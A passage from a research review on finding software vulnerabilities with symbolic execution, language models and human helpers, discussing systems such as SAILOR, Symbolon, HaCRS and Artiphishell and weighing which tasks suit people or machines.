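Shafiuzzaman, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Symbolic Execution with Static Analysis and LLMs for Vulnerability Discovery*, applied this idea to harnesses. A harness is a small program that sets up the code under test and marks which values are unknown, and writing one usually takes an expert. Their system, SAILOR, first uses static analysis to scan code for suspicious patterns without running it. GPT-5 then writes a harness for each suspicious place and revises it over up to 60 turns in response to errors from the compiler and KLEE. If KLEE finds a memory error, SAILOR replays the input that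 triggered it against the project's unmodified code.

One target was a copy operation in binutils, a set of programming tools with 1.84 million lines of code. The function that contains it uses a data structure with more than 40 fields. GPT-5 kept the three fields that mattered, provided 16 bytes of space and left the length of the copy unknown. KLEE returned a length of 17 bytes, which is one more than the space can hold.

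On ten open-source projects, SAILOR confirmed 379 previously unknown vulnerabilities, while a coding agent, Claude Code with the model Opus 4.6, confirmed 12. The two did not have the same task, however. SAILOR worked from a list of 87,385 suspicious places. The agent had full access to each project and unlimited turns but no list, and it kept returning to the same spots. All 11 of its crashes in SQLite were on one line. Without static analysis, SAILOR's total fell to 31. A fairer comparison would give the agent the list too. Of the agent's 12 vulnerabilities, 11 were found by no other method.

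The figure of 379 also needs some caution, because the replay uses the project's real code but the harness still fills in internal data by hand. A crash therefore proves that a function fails in a given state, but an attacker may be unable to produce that state. In the binutils example, the suspicious copy was on line 2699, but the replay crashed on line 2286. SAILOR also confirmed nothing in curl, OpenSSL or SQLite, which together used 37% of its language-model budget. None of the OpenSSL harnesses compiled.

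SAILOR also wasn't compared with experts of the kind Bao has in mind. Shafiuzzaman and colleagues tried 86 human-written harnesses, which confirmed no vulnerabilities, but most were written for fuzzing and 62% failed to compile. Nobody spent two days per program working with KLEE, as Galea and colleagues had.

*Symbolon* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to what those researchers did by hand. The system rewrites a program so that KLEE can explore it more easily, then runs the resulting tests on the original. In the image library libtiff, it gave a loop a fixed length, replaced an unknown memory size with a constant and deleted a print statement. Galea and colleagues had used much the same tricks eight years earlier, but Symbolon learned them without any expert data. It tried rewrites suggested by a language model on 2,416 competition programs, averaging about 50 lines each, and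 kept those whose tests covered more of the original program. This produced a library of 211 reusable skills for about $820.

Zhu and colleagues tested Symbolon on 32 real programs with 16 search strategies. It covered 3.69 times as many lines on average, even after they deducted the time spent on rewriting. Mean memory use fell from 18.9 to 6.7 gigabytes, a factor of 2.8. They also report a 29-fold reduction in peak memory, which is the average of the programs' individual ratios. Adapting the skills to a new program took 21 minutes and cost $11.58 on average. Galea and colleagues needed two days, though the programs and measures differ. Symbolon also helped a fuzzer find 21 unknown bugs in the Linux kernel, two of which the maintainers had acknowledged when the paper appeared.

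The language model depended heavily on specialist knowledge it did not already have. When Zhu and colleagues removed the skill library's explanations of why certain code is hard for symbolic execution, coverage fell by 78%. Symbolon acquired this knowledge from KLEE's feedback with few resources.

Other researchers divide the work in a similar way. In *Defusing Logic Bombs in Symbolic Execution with LLM-Generated Ghost Code* (2026), a language model writes helper code for calculations the solver can't handle, such as a function that works backwards from a result to its input. The solver still checks the conditions on the whole path, and the combination covered more code than KLEE alone.

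It is unclear whether symbolic execution is still worth the effort. *Bug Finding With Agentic Symbolic Execution* (2026) reports on an AI agent that set up the method for 11 Python web applications with more than a million lines of code. It found 221 bugs that the researchers could reproduce, but these were no more numerous or important than the bugs the same language model found by reading the code. Symbolic execution was better at finding unusual inputs that passed the applications' own checks, which the model often missed. The study covered a different programming language and a different kind of bug from SAILOR's, so the results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that SAILOR's lead over the coding agent will not hold everywhere.

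### Where SE-bot could still win

The best remaining argument for SE-bot is that it works on binaries. SAILOR compiles harnesses against a project's source, and Symbolon edits the source, using names and comments as clues to what the code is for. Compilation removes the comments and often most of the names. Someone who has to secure an old drone or medical device may have only the compiled program, and neither paper tests that case. SE-bot has an advantage there for now, but it may not last, because language models can read code reconstructed from a binary.

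SE-bot could also intervene while the engine is running, whereas Symbolon finishes its rewriting before the main run begins. The two approaches could work together, but Symbolon's results suggest that choosing paths well matters less once the program is easier to explore. The best search strategy covered 7.4 times as many lines as the worst on the original programs, but only 1.7 times as many after rewriting. If rewriting works as well on binaries, path prioritisation will help less there too.

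The case for learning from experts is weaker. SyML learned from vulnerable paths and Symbolon from coverage, and both kinds of feedback are easier to collect than records of scarce specialists at work. Expert examples might still teach something that neither signal captures, such as when to give up on a function or which memory size is likely to expose a bug. Bao could test this by training one version of SE-bot on the analysts' choices and another on the results of automated runs, then giving both the same unfamiliar binaries and computing time. The test should also include a language model with a skill library like Symbolon's. If the version trained on experts doesn't find more vulnerabilities, the project could drop its most expensive data and keep the rest of the design.

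## Human studies and competitions: which tasks go to people and which to machines

SE-bot would learn from experts before a search begins. *Rise of the HaCRS* (Shoshitaishvili, Salls and colleagues, 2017) proposed having a machine run the search and ask people for help when it gets stuck. Bao did not take part in that work, but two of the researchers, Yan Shoshitaishvili and Fish Wang, now work with her at ASU.

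### Asking novices for help

HaCRS (human-assisted cyber reasoning system) extends Mechanical Phish, Shellphish's entry in the Cyber Grand Challenge. Mechanical Phish starts with a fuzzer, which makes random changes to an input and keeps the versions that reach new code. The fuzzer eventually stalls, usually at a check that random changes are unlikely to pass. Symbolic execution then tries to solve for an input that passes. This can also fail, either because the conditions are too complex or because progress depends on the program's purpose, which the solver does not represent. For example, a game may run a section of code only after the player wins.

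HaCRS hands such a program to a person as a "tasklet", a small job with clear instructions. The worker gets a short description of the program, logs of earlier sessions and a terminal for typing input. The screen also lists messages the program contains but has not yet printed, and suggested inputs from the machine. The worker tries to make the program do something new. HaCRS then feeds the worker's input to the fuzzer, which alters it further, and later workers can build on the results.

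The task's form depends on the worker's skill. An expert could study a map of the possible routes through the program, while a novice sees only its text input and output. Either way, the computer chooses the tasks and decides which answers to keep.

Shoshitaishvili and colleagues tested the system on 85 of the 250 programs that DARPA commissioned, choosing those that took human-readable input. More than 300 workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, took part without training in program analysis. Five computer science students worked on 23 of the programs.

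| Source of the inputs | Programs crashed | Median share of code reached |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 1 | 47% |
| Fuzzer alone | 28 | 43% |
| Fuzzer and symbolic execution | 36 | 45% |
| Fuzzer and people | 48 | 52% |
| All three | 56 | 53% |

Adding people to the fully automated system raised the number of bugs found from 36 to 56, or by 55%. On their own, people reached more code than the automated system did but crashed only one program. The fuzzer was good at causing crashes in code that had already been reached.

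Symbolic execution added 8 crashes to the fuzzer's 28, and people added 20. Together they added 28, the total of their separate gains, which suggests that they overcame different obstacles. One program took pizza orders and required the crust first, then the cheese, then the toppings. People reached 52% of its code and the automated system 19%. In a calculator program, symbolic execution got stuck in the many paths through the code that reads formulas, while people typed in sums. The fuzzer then added a symbol to one of those sums and crashed the program.

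People were much less useful where common sense didn't apply. On six programs that required technical knowledge and whose behavior had no obvious everyday meaning, people added nothing to the fuzzer's 17% coverage, while symbolic execution raised it to 42%.

The researchers spent only about $2,000 on Mechanical Turk across all their experiments, or roughly $100 for each extra bug. They did not test whether spending the same money on computing would have found as many. The experiment also can't show how much expertise is worth, because the students contributed only 115 inputs, compared with more than 21,000 from the paid crowd workers.

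The HaCRS study favoured people by choosing programs with readable input. An untrained worker would find few useful clues in a drone's control software. The result is also dated, because language models can now supply everyday knowledge, such as how to order a pizza, and might provide much of what the crowd provided in 2017. HaCRS is good evidence that everyday knowledge helps a fuzzer, but it is no longer evidence that a person has to supply it.

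### CHECRS and the choice of whom to ask

DARPA funded a larger version of the idea through its programme Computers and Humans Exploring Software Security, or CHESS. According to DARPA's *CHESS*, skilled hackers needed hundreds or thousands of hours to find one new vulnerability, and automated tools could handle only a few types of vulnerability without help. The agency wanted systems that could work with people of any skill level, including those with no hacking experience.

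CHECRS (Cognitive Human Enhancements for Cyber Reasoning Systems), a project led by Wang, grew out of HaCRS. The award was $11.7 million, of which $6.6 million went to the Arizona State University team, according to the university's *ASU researchers add human ingenuity to automated security tool*. The machine would delegate tasks it did badly to people and work on others while it waited. It would learn from their answers so that it needed less help over time. The targets were much harder than contest programs and included web browsers and operating system kernels.

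Bao was one of the project's co-leaders. Arizona State University describes her as the team's expert in game theory and in how cyber reasoning systems plan their actions, but gives no details of what she would build. A machine that can ask people for help must plan when to ask and whom. Suppose an hour of an expert's time costs $100 and has a 20% chance of getting the search moving again, while an hour of a novice's time costs $10 and has a 10% chance. On average, the machine would spend $500 on experts for each success but $100 on novices, so it should try novices first. If the program is so technical that a novice's chance falls below 2%, the expert is better.

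DARPA planned week-long contests between the human-machine systems and teams of professional analysts, which would have tested the division of labour directly. DARPA now lists CHESS as complete, but its programme page gives no results. The size of the grant shows that DARPA took the idea seriously, but it isn't evidence that the idea worked.

The researchers treated the human role as provisional. The abstract in UC Santa Barbara's *CHECKMATE! SecLab receives $11.7 million grant from DARPA CHESS program* attributes the limits of automation to knowledge and reasoning that machines "do not possess (yet)". Shoshitaishvili likened the autonomous tools of the time to the chess computers of the 1990s, which could win sometimes but not as reliably as a champion like Garry Kasparov. Kasparov lost a match to one of those computers in 1997, so the comparison also suggests that machines could overtake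 human analysts.

### Better tools for people

How much people contribute also depends on the interface. When Shoshitaishvili and colleagues added the suggestions and unseen messages to their workers' screens, the number of useful inputs roughly doubled for programs with an obvious purpose and nearly tripled for the others.

Bao has since worked on the same problem for symbolic execution. She co-wrote *I Can SE Clearly Now* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) for CHI, the main conference on how people use computers. The study investigated whether a graphical interface makes symbolic execution more effective for people looking for vulnerabilities. The SE-bot award helped pay for the study, whose findings bear on whether ordinary developers could use SE-bot.

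Language models can help in a different way, by explaining code in plain words. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects reverse engineering. Several of Bao's colleagues worked on the study, but she did not. The researchers recruited 24 novices and 24 experts. Each participant worked on two programs and could use a language model for one of them, chosen at random. Participants could read the code but not run it. They explained in writing how to get at a secret stored by the program, and two researchers scored each explanation from 0 to 8.

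The main measure was the score divided by the minutes spent. With a model, novices' rate rose by about 98% and no longer differed significantly from experts' rate. Experts gained little. With groups this small, the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that novices and experts were equal. The measure also rewards speed. Someone who scores 2 in 20 minutes gets 0.10 points a minute, more than the 0.08 of someone who scores 6 in 75 minutes and understands the program far better.

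The size of the novices' gain is also uncertain. Basque and colleagues report a rate of 0.07 with a model, but they give the rate without one as 0.04 in one place and 0.06 in another. If 0.06 is correct, the improvement is only about 17%.

With a model, experts identified standard algorithms, such as common forms of encryption and compression, up to 2.4 times faster. But they spent much longer on two functions written specially for the test, so their overall pace hardly changed. The fastest participants typically asked the model about a function when they first opened it and then worked on their own. Those who kept asking about the same function did worse, as did those who relied on the model for long functions.

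Participants who named more functions and variables themselves tended to understand the program better, but names supplied by the model were not linked to better understanding. Basque and colleagues suspect that choosing a name makes the analyst commit to an idea of what the code does. If so, a tool that supplies names can take away work that people would have learned from. One expert in the study worried that novices would get through many programs without understanding them, which is a risk for Bao's plan to give developers tools that don't require specialist training.

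The models did the most harm when participants asked them to find vulnerabilities. Three people reported a nonexistent buffer overflow, a flaw in which data spills past the space set aside for it, after the model suggested it. They spent at least 231% more time than average on the functions concerned. Participants who used the vulnerability feature more tended to score lower. This may be partly because people who were already struggling turned to it, and all participants together used it only 34 times. Explanations written with and without a model were equally likely to contain some kind of misunderstanding.

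These results may not hold for newer models. Recruitment ran in 2024 and 2025, and participants could choose from three of OpenAI's GPT-4 models (4o, 4o-Mini and 4-Turbo), Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini Pro. The built-in features also sent the model one function at a time, whereas current agents can search a whole program and test their own hypotheses.

At a security conference in March 2026, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic said that he had never found a catalogued vulnerability in the Linux kernel before using Claude to look for them. He now considered Claude better at the work than he was, according to notes by an attendee, wkandek (2026). This is one researcher's opinion of his employer's model, which is weaker evidence than an experiment. But he describes something very different from the small gains of 2024 and 2025, so the study's finding about experts is probably its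 most outdated.

### Systems working alone

The AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025, again removed people from the work. Teams had to build systems that could find and fix vulnerabilities automatically, this time in real open-source software. ARPA-H added to the prize money to help protect hospitals and medical devices.

Bao was one of four faculty advisers to the 25-member Shellphish team and helped develop its system, Artiphishell. The system analyses a program's code, fixes the vulnerabilities it finds and retests the program. Arizona State University's *Jackpot! ASU hackers win $2M at Vegas AI competition* (2024) reports that Shellphish was one of seven teams, from more than 40 entries, to win $2 million each in the semifinal. The team had already received $1 million to start work.

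Team Atlanta won the final in August 2025, ahead of Trail of Bits and Theori, so Shellphish finished outside the top three. Arizona State University's *From hackademic to funded founder* calls the team's research "competition-winning" and mentions $2 million in prize money, but that amount is from the semifinal. Reaching the final shows that Artiphishell could do the whole job well enough to beat most entrants, but not how it compares with human analysts, because the teams competed only against one another.

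Wil Gibbs, who co-led the team, told Arizona State University that language models can sound confident and look correct when they are wrong, and that an inattentive user will notice the error only when something breaks. Three of Basque and colleagues' participants had made that mistake.

### Sorting real vulnerabilities from false alarms

Gibbs and several teammates have since founded a company, also called Artiphishell, to address this problem. Its software takes warnings from the scanners that firms already use, checks whether an attacker could reach the suspect code, and then tries to trigger each flaw. If it succeeds, it writes a patch and gives the customer a way to repeat the test. Otherwise, it lowers the warning's priority.

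In a test on 1,000 warnings, Artiphishell reproduced about 50. Gibbs has a company to promote, but customers can easily check the successes by rerunning the evidence themselves. The method is weaker on the other 950 or so warnings, because some may concern real vulnerabilities that the software failed to trigger. Arizona State University gives no estimate of how many. This happened with SAILOR, whose symbolic execution detected a flaw in the database SQLite that another method had also found. Shafiuzzaman and colleagues could not confirm the flaw by replay because the generated input did not recreate the necessary database state.

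When machines report suspected vulnerabilities without testing them, people have to do the testing. ObjectSecurity's *attackers need one vulnerability* cites Bugcrowd, a company that handles vulnerability reports for other firms, as saying that its queues grew by more than 334% in three weeks in March 2026. Many of the reports had little evidence, and nobody had verified them before sending them. The curl project had stopped paying for reports in January, after the share that proved genuine fell below 5%. ObjectSecurity's account is a company blog post, so its figures deserve some caution. Even if they are wrong, anyone who uses a machine to find a vulnerability should also have it produce a test that the recipient can run.

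Such a test shows whether a program fails, but deciding what to fix first also depends on the consequences. A crash in a program that nobody uses can wait, while a less dramatic flaw in a hospital's infusion pumps may be urgent. Artiphishell can check whether an attacker could reach a flaw, but its customers know better what would happen if one did.

There is even less evidence on patching, and none of these studies compared machine-written patches with those of experienced developers. A system can check a patch by rerunning the input that caused the failure and confirming that the program still passes its tests. But a patch can pass both checks and still leave a closely related flaw in place, or break a feature that the tests don't cover. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues suggested in 2017 that people could help verify automatic patches, but left the idea for later work.

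### Machines as reviewers

ASU researchers have also organised a trial of AI in peer review, a task that usually falls to senior experts. Arizona State University's *When hackers are no longer human* (2026) describes plans for SynSec, a security conference scheduled for 22 and 23 October 2026 in Scottsdale, Arizona. Papers in its main track had to list an AI as first author and explain what the AI and the human contributors had each done. An all-AI committee would review the submissions, and a "shadow" committee of human experts would review the same papers for comparison. The organisers, led by Shoshitaishvili, promised to publish the AI reviewers' reasoning alongside the accepted papers.

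This design is better than those behind most of the evidence above, because people and machines do the same task on the same material. The organisers do not appear to have published the comparison yet. Agreement between the committees will be easy to measure but hard to interpret, since human reviewers often disagree with one another and can share the same blind spots. A more useful check would be to rerun the papers' experiments and see which committee was better at spotting the ones that failed.

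Shoshitaishvili expects researchers to move from solving problems themselves to directing and supervising AI systems. That would reverse the arrangement in HaCRS, where the machine directed the work and people solved the problems it couldn't.

### Who should do what

None of these experiments or contests tested decisions about whether to disclose a vulnerability, so the judgement in the last row of the table is based on the earlier argument that people must choose whose losses count.

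| Task | Who does it better | How firm the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Machines do most of the searching better; people have helped where a program's purpose matters | Fairly firm for the systems of 2017, weak for current models, which may no longer need that help |
| Confirming | Machines, if they can reproduce the failure; otherwise people | Firm for failures that anyone can rerun, weak for warnings that a machine has failed to reproduce |
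| Ranking | Machines for a first sort, people for judging the consequences | Weak: one company's test, with no human comparison |
| Patching | Unclear, though machines can do it unaided | Weak: contests show that it is possible, but nobody compared the patches with developers' work |
| Deciding on disclosure | People, with machines calculating the likely results of each option | Untested: the case rests on argument |
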